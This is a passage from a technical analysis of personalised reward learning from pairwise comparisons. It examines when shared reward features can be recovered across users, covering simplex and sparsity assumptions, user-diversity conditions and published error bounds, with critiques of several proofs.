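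Even a population that meets the condition may not be varied enough for real data. In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note that under the ordinary condition, arbitrarily small errors can move the smallest simplex far from the truth. They prove that recovery survives noise if the users' convex hull contains the part of a larger ball that lies inside the simplex. The tolerable noise shrinks to zero as the larger ball shrinks to the ordinary one. At the other extreme, with a user at every corner, the error in the features is at most proportional to the noise; otherwise the bound is proportional to the square root of the noise. The noise level is the largest error in any data point, so if each data point is a user's estimated reward direction, one user with very few answers can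 invalidate the guarantee.

Bose and colleagues simulated users who are close to this ideal. They drew each user's weights over ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to one, with parameter 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The squares of a user's weights add up to 0.1 if the weights are all equal and to 1 if the user is at a corner. The expected sum is 0.99 for the smallest parameter and still 0.55 for the largest, which they call "near uniform". Real users may be much less extreme. The experiments also measured only prediction, so they don't show whether LoRe found the corners even in this favourable case.

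Non-negative matrix factorization requires both factors to be non-negative, so it doesn't need to minimise volume. Vu Thanh and colleagues report that the factorization is unique if both factors are sufficiently scattered. This result doesn't apply to comparisons, because swapping the labels A and B flips the sign of every feature difference. Their own method puts upper and lower bounds on the basis vectors, which suits film ratings from 1 to 5, but rewards learned from comparisons have no natural bounds.

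### The cost of forbidding negative weights

Simplex weights also restrict which tastes a model can represent. With one feature, the only possible weight is 1, so every user has the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users who disagreed about 37% of the distinct response pairs. LoRe with one feature was right 50.9% of the time, about as good as guessing. Their method, which allows negative weights, was right 89.0% of the time. With a second feature, LoRe reached 88.8%.

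Eldagla and colleagues explain that one feature v with a signed weight gives the same rewards as two features, v and −v, with non-negative weights. If the two weights must also sum to one, they produce only the multiples cv with c between −1 and 1, but this is enough for any finite group of users if v is long enough. In general, replacing k signed features takes k + 1 features whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The vectors for users 1, 2 and 3 do not lie on one line, so two such features, which produce only a segment, cannot represent all three users, but three features, which produce a triangle, can.

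The extra feature violates the uniqueness theorem's assumption that features are linearly independent. For v and −v, the determinant of VVᵀ is zero whatever the length of v, so minimising the determinant cannot determine that length. A method would have to minimise the length of the segment between v and −v instead.

### Users who ignore most features

Another way to find the simplex is to search for the faces that contain the most data points. Abdolali and Gillis (2020) do this in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* and say that it usually works under much weaker conditions than sufficient scattering. A user lies on a face when they give one feature no weight. In the table above, the true triangle and the smaller one both have two users on each edge, so counting users cannot distinguish them. Three more users, each splitting their weight evenly between a different pair of features,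 would raise the count to three on each true edge and leave it at two on each edge of the smaller triangle.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, use zeros without requiring the other weights to be positive. They study many prediction tasks that share a set of features, each task using only some of them. Treating every user as a task and every response pair as an input, their conditions become:

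- The user vectors and the feature differences each span all k dimensions, which leaves only a change of basis open.
- Among users who care about the same set of features, the weights vary freely. The probability that they satisfy any particular linear relation is zero.
- For every feature, the users who ignore it care, between them, about all the others.
- There are infinitely many users, and the feature map is continuous.

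By the theorem, a feature map recovers the true features, up to order and scale, if it fits perfectly and no user needs more non-zero weights under it than they truly have.

A change of basis turns w_u into Lw_u, where L = R⁻ᵀ. Consider the users who care about exactly the features in some set S. Because their weights vary freely, a row of L gives them a zero weight only if all its entries in the columns of S are zero. Since L is invertible, we can pair each feature j with a different row σ(j) whose entry in column j is non-zero. The rows paired with the features in S already give these users as many non-zero weights as they are allowed. Every other row must therefore be zero in the columns of S, including row σ(j) for any feature j outside S. Between them, the users who ignore j care about all the other features, so the only non-zero entry in row σ(j) is in column j. This is true for every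 j, so L can only reorder and rescale the weights.

Sparsity can favour the wrong features if the weights do not vary freely. Suppose there are three types of user, with weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) on brevity, formality and humour. If the features are instead "brevity plus formality", "formality plus humour" and "brevity plus humour", every user has one non-zero weight rather than two. A user with weights (2, 1, 0) would expose the mistake, because they need three non-zero weights on the combined features (1.5, −0.5 and 0.5) but only two on the original ones.

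The coverage condition can fail too if everyone who cares about formality also cares about brevity. We can then add any multiple of brevity to the formality feature and adjust the brevity weights without giving any user more non-zero weights. If all users care at least slightly about every feature, there are no zero weights to help identify the axes, which seems a serious worry for broad qualities like clarity.

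Counting non-zero weights makes the optimisation intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalise the sizes of the weights instead. They also normalise the features so that rescaling them cannot lower the penalty. They tested the method on computer-generated images of simple shapes, with labels that were sparse weighted sums of known factors plus Gaussian noise. It recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated, whereas an alternative that assumes independent factors did much worse. These labels were numbers, which carry more information than a choice between two responses. Recovery also depended on the strength of the penalty, which cannot be chosen using accuracy on held-out data.

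### Features chosen in advance

Developers can avoid the search for axes by defining the features before they collect any comparisons. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Bayesian Pairwise Merging. The method uses existing scoring functions as features: 29 for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories. It trains a version of a language model to score well on each feature, infers a user's weights from comparisons, and averages the models' parameters using those weights.

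Since φ is known, R must be the identity. The remaining unknowns are the weights w, which are non-negative and sum to one, and a temperature τ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The log-odds of a choice are w·d/τ, where d is the difference in feature scores divided by its largest absolute entry. If the differences d span all the feature dimensions, comparisons determine the ratio β = w/τ. Because the weights sum to one, τ = 1/(sum of β) and w = τβ. Separating w from τ this way is a convention, so a low τ could still mean either strong feelings or careful answers. Dividing by the largest entry also discards the size of the difference, so a response that is slightly briefer counts as much as one that is far briefer.

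Members of the population must judge by the listed features, and in the listed direction. Suppose a user cares only about humour, but the list contains only brevity and formality. If the funnier response in every pair is also the briefer one, the method will give brevity a positive weight and mispredict the user's judgement of a long, funny response. The lowest weight it can give formality is zero, even for a user who dislikes it. Shen and colleagues compared their method with one that allows negative weights, using 100 comparisons per simulated user. When those users judged the outputs and expressed a preference, they chose Bayesian Pairwise Merging only 24% of the time for radiology summaries and 16% for captions. The two methods also average the models differently, so negative weights may not explain the whole gap.

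A name does not fully define a feature, either. Eldagla and colleagues twice built directions for six concepts from contrasting texts, using the same prompts but a different language model to write the texts each time. The average cosine between the two versions was 0.67. For "repetition" it was −0.25, so a user who seemed to like repetition under one version might seem to dislike it under the other.

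Even with well-defined features, a few comparisons provide little information for estimating many weights. Shen and colleagues prove that ten comparisons can directly inform at most 10 of the 28 directions in which 29 weights that sum to one can vary. In the remaining directions, the estimate relies on the prior, the distribution of weights assumed before any answers arrive.

Shen and colleagues also checked their uncertainty estimates in simulations. Their 90% intervals for the entries of β contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But they drew the simulated users from the same model and prior that the method assumes, and changing the prior reduced coverage in some settings. Intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and had similar coverage, so 10 or 25 comparisons did little to narrow the estimate of any user's β.

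## How varied the users must be to recover the shared features

Developers who have no list of features in advance must learn the features from users' answers, which they can do only to the extent that users differ. If the log-odds are known exactly, the user vectors only need to span all k dimensions, however slightly they extend in some of them. Real answers give only noisy estimates of the log-odds, so how far the vectors extend also matters. Suppose users' weights on formality range only from −0.05 to 0.05. When two responses differ by one unit of formality and nothing else, the user who likes formality most picks the more formal one 51.2% of the time. It would take several thousand answers to distinguish that user from someone choosing at random.

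Park and colleagues worked out how accurately one can learn the features from N users who each answer N_p comparisons. Their result depends on four assumptions, some of which are much stronger than they look.

### The four assumptions

Write W for the k × N matrix whose columns are the true user vectors.

- Realizability: the true rewards have the form w_u·φ(x, y) for some feature map φ in the class that the developers search, and no user vector is longer than some bound B.
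- Diversity: the k-th largest singular value of W satisfies σ_k²(W) ≥ Ω(N/k), meaning that it is at least cN/k for some constant c > 0.
- Uniqueness: if two feature maps give nearly the same rewards for a diverse set of user vectors, some rotation or reflection nearly turns one map into the other, on every response.
- Uniform concentration: in a large enough sample of response pairs, the covariances of the feature differences are within 10% of their true values, for all feature maps in the class at once.

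Any theorem about recovering the shared-feature model needs some version of realizability, because realizability is the assumption that the model holds. In practice, people's tastes probably lie partly outside any space of k features. *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) shows, in theory and in simulations, that for families of linear prediction problems, recovery of the shared space depends on how much of the true variation lies inside it, as well as on the number of problems and the number of samples per problem.

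### Where the diversity condition comes from

The diversity condition comes from multi-task learning, in which a model learns many related prediction problems together. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied T regression tasks with n₁ examples each. Every task uses the same k features of a d-dimensional input but has its own weights, as users do here. Earlier work had assumed only that the tasks were independent draws from one distribution. Du and colleagues explain that under this assumption alone, the error on a new task can remain of order 1/√T, however many examples each old task has.

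They replaced that assumption with σ_k²(W) ≥ Ω(T/k), along with conditions on the inputs. The error on a new task with n₂ examples is of order dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂, compared with d/n₂ for learning the task alone. Every example from every task now helps to learn the features.

*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) reached a similar result at the same time. It measures diversity by ν, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of w_t w_tᵀ over tasks. ν must be positive because a feature that every user ignores, as with formality in the earlier example, cannot be recovered. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) extends the idea to nonlinear features and general losses, so the need for diversity does not depend on squared error.

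As an example, Du and colleagues say that tasks meet the condition with high probability if each weight vector is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and roughly equal variance in every direction. For users, a mean of zero would imply that as many people dislike each feature as like it. That might be true of formality but is hard to believe of accuracy, since few people prefer false answers.

### How even the spread has to be

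The quantity σ_k²(W) is the minimum, over all unit vectors v, of the sum of (v·w_u)² across users. It measures the total squared weight that users put on the direction they collectively care about least. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the user vectors, so if those lengths are fixed, putting more weight on one direction leaves less for others.

With 1,000 users, eight features and user vectors of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 1,000. An even spread gives each direction 125, which is N/k, so the constant c is 1, its largest possible value. If 90% of the squared length lies on one shared direction, the other seven share 100, an average of about 14. The weakest direction gets no more than that average, so c is at most about 14/125, or 0.11.

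This lopsided population satisfies the condition with c = 0.11 if the other seven directions are equally represented, because Ω permits any positive constant. Du and colleagues describe the condition as equivalent to a bounded ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, which is correct only when k is fixed. If 90% of the squared length lies along one direction and the rest is spread evenly, c stays above 0.1 for any k, but the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared singular value is 9(k − 1), which is 63 for eight features and 891 for a hundred.

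For linear maps, the error in the learned features grows in proportion to 1/c, as proved below. The lopsided population needs about nine times as many answers as the even one to get the same guarantee. Niche tastes require far more answers. If exactly one user in the thousand cares about humour, and about nothing else, the weakest direction gets 1 instead of 125, and the same guarantee takes 125 times as many answers.

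These numbers all depend on the scale of the features, because stretching a feature shrinks every user's weight on it. If the feature map is linear, φ(x, y) = V e(x, y), and the rows of V are orthonormal, the scale is fixed, and W has the same singular values as VᵀW, the matrix of users' reward directions in embedding space. The condition is then about how widely those directions spread, although rescaling the embedding would still change the numbers.

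### Why agreement makes recovery harder

The diversity condition uses the raw user vectors, so a taste that everyone shares counts towards it. Let m be the average user vector and C the covariance of the users around that average. Then

(1/N) WWᵀ = mmᵀ + C.

The first term covers only the direction of m. C, which captures disagreement among users, must cover the other k − 1 directions.

The table shows the difference in the running example. It gives the sum of squared weights along two directions, each scaled to length 1: "brevity plus formality", (1, 1), and "brevity minus formality", (1, −1).

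| Users | Measured from | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Zero | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Their average | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Zero | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Their average | 1/3 | 1 |

Users 1 and 2 are as diverse as two users can be by the raw measure, even though their deviations from the average lie on a single line. Adding user 3 triples the raw spread along (1, 1) but leaves the spread in the weaker direction unchanged.

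Suppose the shared direction in the eight-feature example is the average taste. The users then agree about most of what they want, and the developers have to recover the other seven features from deviations that make up a tenth of the squared length. If the users agreed completely, the developers could learn only one reward direction, however many people they asked.

Strictly, the problem is a lack of disagreement among users. Adding the same vector to every user's tastes, while leaving their mean-zero deviations unchanged, does not lower the weakest singular value. But user vectors have bounded length, so a longer shared part leaves less room for deviations. A large shared part can also make differences between users harder to detect, an effect the singular values do not capture. Under Bradley–Terry, a small change in log-odds changes the choice probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. This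 factor is 0.25 when the population is split evenly and about 0.045 when the shared part of the log-odds is 3. A pair on which nearly everyone picks the same item therefore gives little information about how users differ.

The distinction matters for methods that first fit a population direction and then look for features in the per-user deviations, because they can recover a direction only if C itself is large in that direction.

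### What the uniqueness assumption takes for granted

If the log-odds are exact and the users are varied enough, two models that fit equally well differ by some invertible matrix R. Uniqueness also requires that R be a rotation or reflection, that small errors in rewards imply small errors in features, and that closeness on average over some distribution of responses imply closeness on every response.

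An ordinary neural network fails the first of these, because stretching one feature and shrinking every user's weight on it by the same factor leaves all rewards unchanged but is not a rotation. Developers could rule this out by normalising the features, for example by making them uncorrelated with equal variance over the training pairs. Even then, two networks might agree on almost every response and differ greatly on a few rare ones. For neural networks, then, assuming uniqueness means assuming most of what a recovery theorem is supposed to prove, which is that a model that predicts well has found the right features.

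Park and colleagues' proof for linear maps with orthonormal rows requires embeddings that vary in every direction, and it uses a standard theorem about how errors in a matrix affect its singular vectors. A more direct argument shows where the diversity condition enters. It uses the embedding difference between A and B, because comparisons reveal only reward differences. Let λ be the smallest average squared value of this difference along any unit direction, and assume λ > 0. Let V̂ and Ŵ be the fitted versions of V and W, and let ε be the average squared error in the fitted reward differences, over all users and the distribution of pairs. Below, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

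1. An error in a user's reward direction produces an average squared prediction error at least λ times its squared length. Summing over users gives ‖VᵀW − V̂ᵀŴ‖² ≤ Nε/λ.
2. Project both matrices onto the directions outside the fitted feature space. This removes V̂ᵀŴ entirely and cannot increase the norm. If E is the part of Vᵀ outside the fitted space, then ‖EW‖² ≤ Nε/λ.
3. Every direction of the true feature space has a squared weight of at least σ_k²(W), so ‖EW‖² ≥ σ_k²(W)‖E‖². Hence ‖E‖² ≤ Nε/(λσ_k²(W)).
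4. If σ_k²(W) = cN/k, this becomes ‖E‖² ≤ kε/(cλ). Some rotation or reflection P then satisfies ‖V − PV̂‖² ≤ 2‖E‖².

The factor k/c is 8 for the even population, 70 for the population with 90% of its squared length on one direction, and 1,000 for the one with a single humour enthusiast. The argument also includes a factor of 1/λ, which grows as the questions become less informative. Park and colleagues fold λ into an unspecified constant, but λ could be very small for an embedding with thousands of dimensions, some of which may hardly vary between the two responses in a pair.

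### From good predictions to good features

The feature guarantee, Corollary 3.1 in Park and colleagues' paper, follows from the assumptions in three steps. First, a maximum-likelihood fit gives the observed answers at least as high a likelihood as the true model does, so its choice probabilities are close to the true ones on average. Second, if rewards stay between −R and R, the slope of the logistic function has a positive minimum over the possible reward differences, so close probabilities imply close reward differences. Third, under the diversity and uniqueness assumptions, close reward differences imply that the learned features are close to the true ones.

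For user vectors of length at most 1, the corollary guarantees a rotation or reflection P such that, for every response pair p,

‖δ_p − Pδ̂_p‖² ≤ constant × kκ²L/(N N_p).

Here δ_p is the true feature difference and δ̂_p is the fitted one. L measures the size of the class of models. For a linear map, it is about the number of free parameters, dk + Nk, times a logarithm. κ is 1 divided by the minimum slope, or 2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R), which is 9.5 for R = 1 and 57 for R = 2. The bound contains κ² because it covers the worst case, in which every answer is nearly certain and so carries little information. Typical data should be more informative.

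Their Theorem 3.1 concerns what a user loses when a language model learns from the fitted rewards. The loss is the gap in that user's true average reward between a target policy, such as the best possible one, and the policy that the method chooses. (A policy is a rule for choosing responses.) To guard against errors in the fit, the method scores each policy by the least favourable reward function that remains plausible. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small regularisation term, the loss is at most

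coverage × √(kL/(N N_p) + k/N_p).

The coverage factor is larger when the compared responses differ from those the target policy would produce. The term k/N_p comes from estimating one user's own weights. With L ≈ dk + Nk, the shared term kL/(N N_p) splits into dk²/(N N_p) + k²/N_p, and only the first of these shrinks as more users join.

The table shows the size of each part for d = 4,096 and k = 8. It also shows d/N_p, the usual order of the squared error when fitting a linear reward to one person's answers alone. The numbers leave out constants, so they are useful only for comparison.

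| Users | Answers each | dk²/(N N_p) | k²/N_p | k/N_p | Separate fits, d/N_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 41 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 4.1 |

Pooling helps a great deal in every row. But with 100 answers per user, going from 1,000 users to 100,000 does not change k²/N_p, which is eight times the term for estimating one user's own weights. k²/N_p also appears in the bound on the features. With 20 answers per user, it would be 3.2 before constants, too large for the bound to guarantee anything about features of ordinary size.

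### Which part of the error is unavoidable

Park and colleagues also prove (Theorem 3.3) that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times √(k/N_p), multiplied by a coverage factor. Their construction fixes the features and uses k/3 prompts with three possible responses each. For each prompt, a hidden two-way choice in the user's weights determines which response is best. Other users' answers carry no information about those choices, so recruiting more users doesn't help.

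The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about √k, or 2.8 for eight features, because it contains k²/N_p where the lower bound has k/N_p. Park and colleagues acknowledge this gap for linear maps and leave it open. They describe the method as near-optimal for general feature maps when L is small enough, but L has to account for k weights for each of N users, so it is at least of order Nk and the gap remains.

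In linear regression, the extra term is avoidable. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that the bound of Du and colleagues has a corresponding term, which doesn't vanish as the number of tasks grows if the number of examples per task is fixed. Their own estimator avoids it by averaging y²xxᵀ over all examples, where x is the input and y the outcome, and taking the top k singular vectors. This can recover the features even when each task has too few examples to learn its weights. The method does not carry over directly to comparisons, because if we code a choice as +1 or −1, y² is always 1 and the average carries no information about preferences, only about the embeddings.

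Park and colleagues' proof of Theorem 3.1 also assumes uniform concentration for each user's own N_p comparisons. For linear maps, this takes a sample of order d, up to logarithms, because the concentration has to hold for every possible map at once. (For two fixed maps, a sample of order k would be enough.) With 4,096-number embeddings, every user would therefore have to answer thousands of questions. Pooling would still reduce the error with that many answers, but the theorem does not cover people who answer 20 questions, the case that made sharing features attractive. Corollary 3.1 does not use this assumption, so its guarantee on the features does not require this many comparisons per user, though it still includes the k²/N_p term.

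### A guarantee for small groups without diversity

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, apply the shared-feature model to groups of people, aiming to serve the worst-off group well. They assume that each annotator's group is known, that the map is linear, and that each group's weights are non-negative and sum to one. They do not assume diversity or uniqueness. This is reasonable for their goal of accurate rewards, because a model can have accurate rewards for known groups without having the right features.

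Their error bound is harder to accept. For every group, it falls as 1/√N, where N is now the total number of comparisons from all groups, and it has no term for the group's own share. A minority that supplied ten comparisons would get the same guarantee as a majority that supplied ten thousand. This conflicts with the lower bound of Park and colleagues, in which the number of answers a user gives limits how well anyone can learn that user's weights.

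The proof in the extended version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), sums terms that each contain one group's error. It then factors that error out of the sum, which is valid only if the error is the same for every group.

The bound cannot hold in general. Suppose there are at least as many features as groups. We can set a separate feature equal to each group's reward and give the group a weight of one on that feature. The shared model can then represent any collection of separate rewards within the same length limit. If the embeddings are fixed, fitting the shared model by maximum likelihood gives the same rewards as fitting each group separately, so the minority gains nothing from the majority's data.

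Both main experiments fall into this case. Each simulates two groups of users. The film review experiment has two features, and the school mathematics experiment has 16. Two group vectors span at most two dimensions, so at least 14 of the 16 features are unidentifiable. The baseline is MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group. Each method's score is the minority group's average rating of the final model's responses.

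| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared model did better for every minority share on reviews and for the three smallest shares on mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gains to traits the groups share, such as a liking for concise reviews. But if the embeddings were fixed, both methods could represent the same rewards, and the gains would have to come from how the extra layer affects training. The shared model's mathematics score also fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority grew from 1% to 20%, which is odd if the problem is scarce minority data.

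### Sharing weight updates instead of features

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), relaxes realizability. Each user has a full d₁ × d₂ matrix of reward-model parameters, which starts at some initial value. The method learns a change to this matrix of the form BW_u, where all users share the d₁ × k matrix B and each user has their own k × d₂ matrix W_u. The true changes need not have this form. The method looks for the best rank-k approximation to the matrix formed by placing all users' true changes side by side.

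Two quantities describe the population. The first, ν, is the k-th squared singular value of the wide matrix divided by N, as in multi-task learning. The second, Σ_tail, is the sum of all later squared singular values and measures what k shared directions leave out. The bound on a user's loss has a shared term of order k(d₁ + Nd₂)/(N N_p ν), a personal term of order kd₂/N_p, and bias terms that remain however much data there is, unless k directions capture every user exactly. With d₂ = 1 and ν = 1/k, the shared term matches that of Park and colleagues, including the part that more users cannot reduce.

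Liu and colleagues interpret ν in the opposite way to Park and colleagues. They describe a large ν as low diversity and write that greater similarity among users makes the estimate of B more accurate. When d₂ = 1, the reverse is true. If all users need the same change, the wide matrix has rank 1, so ν is zero for any k above 1 and the bound becomes infinite. Similarity does help in another way, by making Σ_tail small when a few directions describe all users.

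When d₂ is larger, ν is less closely tied to diversity, because one user's change can have rank k by itself and ν can be positive even if all users are identical. In that case, the method could recover the directions in which the parameters moved without finding any feature on which people differ. The value of ν also depends on the initial model, since it measures changes from that model. If the initial model already fits the average user, ν measures the spread around the average, and the users' shared taste doesn't contribute.

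The theorem about recovering B also requires that different parameters produce noticeably different rewards, an assumption Liu and colleagues don't state. They do assume limits on how quickly rewards can change as the parameters change, but a reward function that ignored its parameters would satisfy those limits, and no amount of data would then determine B. Recovering B therefore requires some form of uniqueness, which they set out to avoid.

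The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and the five raters with the most comparisons, 5,373 each. The best versions of the method predicted 74.65% of held-out choices with Llama-3 8B and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best competing methods. These gains are modest and come from people with unusually long records. Since the true B is unknown for real raters, the results don't show how closely the method recovered it.

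## Good decisions without full recovery, and transfer to new users

Even when users differ too little to reveal every feature, developers may still be able to serve those users well, but serving new users is harder.

### A feature that no training user cares about

Suppose responses differ in brevity and formality, and the three training users have the weight vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), so they all ignore formality. Their answers don't determine the second feature, so the fitted model might use the number of commas in place of formality and still predict all three users perfectly.

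A new user then arrives with weights (1, 2) on brevity and formality. The developers freeze the features and fit two weights to the new user's answers. If brevity and commas are both unrelated to formality in the pairs shown, the best fit has a positive weight on brevity and none on commas. In a pair where A is one unit briefer, B is one unit more formal, and both have the same number of commas, the user's log-odds of choosing A are 1 − 2 = −1. They choose A only 27% of the time, but the model predicts that they prefer A. More answers don't help, because no weights on brevity and commas can represent a preference for formality. If the more formal responses in the pairs also contained more commas, the model would wrongly favour slang with plenty of commas.

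The developers can be sure of serving a newcomer whose vector is a linear combination of the training users' vectors. The newcomer's log-odds are then the same combination of the training users' log-odds, as they were for user 3. In this example, the developers could therefore serve someone with the vector (5, 0). User diversity guarantees that every possible newcomer's vector is such a combination, which may be more than a particular application needs.

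### Guarantees with and without diversity

Park and colleagues prove one result that assumes only realizability, meaning that the true rewards have the shared form. It bounds the squared error in the fitted reward differences, averaged over the N training users, by a constant times κ²L/(N N_p). Here N_p is the number of answers per user, L measures the size of the model class, and κ grows as choices become more predictable. The bound needs no diversity assumption because it concerns only the rewards of people in the data.

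Their Theorem F.1 extends this to decisions. It adds up, over all training users, the true reward lost by using the learned policies instead of the target ones, and bounds the total by

C_max × √(constant × κ²NL/N_p),

where C_max is the largest coverage factor of any user. Dividing by N gives an average loss of order √(L/(N N_p)). With a linear map, this is smaller by a factor of about √k than their bound for each user under diversity. An average is easier to control because it can hide a few badly served people, such as one humour enthusiast among a thousand users. For any particular user, Corollary F.1 guarantees only a loss of order √(L/N_p), and Park and colleagues note that this does not shrink as more users join. With a linear map it actually grows, because L includes k weights for every user.

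The proof of Theorem F.1 has a gap where it moves from rewards to decisions. The method scores policies with the least favourable reward function, which can differ between users, but the proof applies the bound on average error as though every user had the same one. Each user's worst case could use up the whole allowance for error, so the argument supports only the corollary's bound for each user, which makes the total larger by a factor of √N. The average bound holds if the developers use the same fitted model to choose every policy and the data cover both the chosen and the target policies.

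In Theorem 3.2, Park and colleagues give new users essentially the same bound as training users, but they assume diversity, uniqueness and uniform concentration. (The newcomer's reward must also have the shared form.)

The table compares the squared bounds for a linear map with d = 4,096 and k = 8, fitted to 1,000 users with 100 answers each. It leaves out constants, logarithms and coverage factors.

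| Quantity | Needs diversity? | Squared bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error, average training user | No | dk/(N N_p) + k/N_p | 0.41 |
| Loss, any one training user | No | (dk + Nk)/N_p | 408 |
| Loss, any one training user | Yes | dk²/(N N_p) + k²/N_p + k/N_p | 3.3 |
| Loss, new user | Yes | dk²/(N N_p) + k²/N_p + k/N_p | 3.3 |

The figure in the second row is ten times worse than the 41 for fitting each user separately. So without diversity, pooling has a good guarantee for the average user's rewards but not for any particular user's.

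### Diversity that matters for decisions

Kang requires the model only to rank each user's best response first. In each round, a user and a prompt arrive at random, and the system draws K responses with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(ηR̂(x, y)), where π₀ is a fixed reference model, R̂ is the fitted reward and η controls how strongly the system favours high rewards. The user picks one response, with Bradley–Terry probabilities when K is 2, and the system refits the shared features and user vectors to all the choices so far.

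The regret in a round is the user's true reward for their best response minus their true reward for the response the fitted model ranks first. If rewards lie between −B and B, every response keeps at least e^(−2ηB) of its reference probability, so the system never stops exploring. Regret doesn't count the responses drawn to gather answers, so it leaves out the reward users lose to exploration.

Kang shows that, under two background conditions, a model's average regret per round is either zero or at least some positive number ε. First, the set of possible true models must be compact (roughly, bounded and containing its own limits), and rewards must vary continuously. Second, there must be a uniform gap, meaning that under every possible true model, and for almost every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed Δ_min > 0.

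The diversity condition compares a possible truth, with features φ and user vectors w_u, with an alternative that has features φ′ and user vectors w′_u. Let g be the difference φ′ − φ after subtracting each map's average over the reference model's responses to the prompt, and let G be the average of w_u w_uᵀ over users. Then E[gᵀGg] is the average squared change in users' rewards when the features change but the user vectors stay the same. Define D(r) as the infimum of this quantity over all pairs of models for which

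- every w′_u is within distance r of w_u, and
- using the alternative's recommendations costs at least ε per round under the truth.

The condition is that lim inf D(r) > 0 as r → 0. This means that any change in the features that would make the recommendations worse must also noticeably change the rewards of the users in the data. Kang calls this decision-relevant user diversity and proves that it holds whenever G has full rank under every possible truth, meaning that the user vectors span all k dimensions.

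When the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed number however long the system runs. Any model that makes suboptimal recommendations must fit the answers worse than the true model does, by at least some fixed amount γ per round. Because the system keeps exploring, evidence against such models accumulates, and the probability that one of them still fits best after t rounds is at most 2Ne^(−ct), where N is the number of models needed to approximate the whole class and c is proportional to γ². The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, which keeps total regret bounded.

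With two responses per round, η = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the resulting bound is more than nine million even under the most favourable values of the other constants. Regret in one round cannot exceed 2, so the theorem improves on that limit only after more than four million rounds.

When the condition fails, Kang proves that regret must keep growing. For any learner that samples within a constant factor of the reference model, some possible truth leads to regret of at least

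(Δ_min ε/(8Δ_max)) log T

after T rounds, where Δ_max is the largest possible regret in one round. The proof finds two models that give nearly identical rewards but recommend different responses on a fixed share of prompts. No learner can tell them apart quickly.

### Can the condition fail?

Kang also proves a theorem for offline learning, where developers fit the model once to n comparisons of responses from the reference model. The probability of a poor recommendation again falls exponentially in n, so reaching an expected regret of ε′ takes on the order of log(1/ε′) comparisons. The theorem assumes compactness and the gap but not diversity. This suggests that diversity may not be necessary online either, since the users and the models are the same.

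In fact the background conditions already imply diversity. Suppose the condition fails.

1. There must then be a sequence of truths and alternatives whose user vectors get closer and closer and for which E[gᵀGg] tends to zero, while the alternative always costs at least ε per round.
2. User u's reward under the alternative differs from their true reward by w_u·g + (w′_u − w_u)·φ′, with φ′ centred as before. The average square of the first term is E[gᵀGg], which tends to zero. The second term also tends to zero, because the features are bounded. The two models' rewards therefore converge on average.
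3. By compactness, some subsequence of truths and alternatives converges to a pair of limiting models, with rewards converging uniformly. By step 2 the limiting models have the same rewards on average. Since rewards are continuous, they agree on every response that the reference model can produce, for almost every user and prompt.
4. The largest difference between the truth's rewards and the alternative's, δ, therefore tends to zero along this subsequence. A response that is best under the alternative can cost at most 2δ under the truth, so the regret eventually drops below ε, which contradicts step 1.

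The argument doesn't use the rank of G. If all users ignore formality, changing the formality feature affects neither their rewards nor their recommendations, so it doesn't count as a failure of diversity. The gap is used only to set the threshold ε.

Two results in Kang's appendix also imply that the logarithmic lower bound is true but applies to no case. The appendix derives the minimum loss difference γ from compactness and the gap, calling it automatic, and then separately proves that such a γ exists if and only if the diversity condition holds. The proof of the lower bound also suggests this problem, because choosing the two models even closer together for each T would prove, by the same steps, that regret grows in proportion to T, which is much worse than log T.

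Under these assumptions the diversity condition always holds, so the claim that it is necessary and sufficient is not very informative. Kang wanted to explain why personalised reward models beat ordinary ones in some studies but not in others, and a condition that always holds can't explain that difference. The upper bound still holds and is stronger than claimed, because known users eventually get the right recommendations whether or not their vectors span the feature space. Diversity could still affect how long this takes, since compactness guarantees that γ is positive but not that it is large. These results don't extend to new users, because the theorems measure regret only for users who are already supplying answers.

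### How realistic is the gap?

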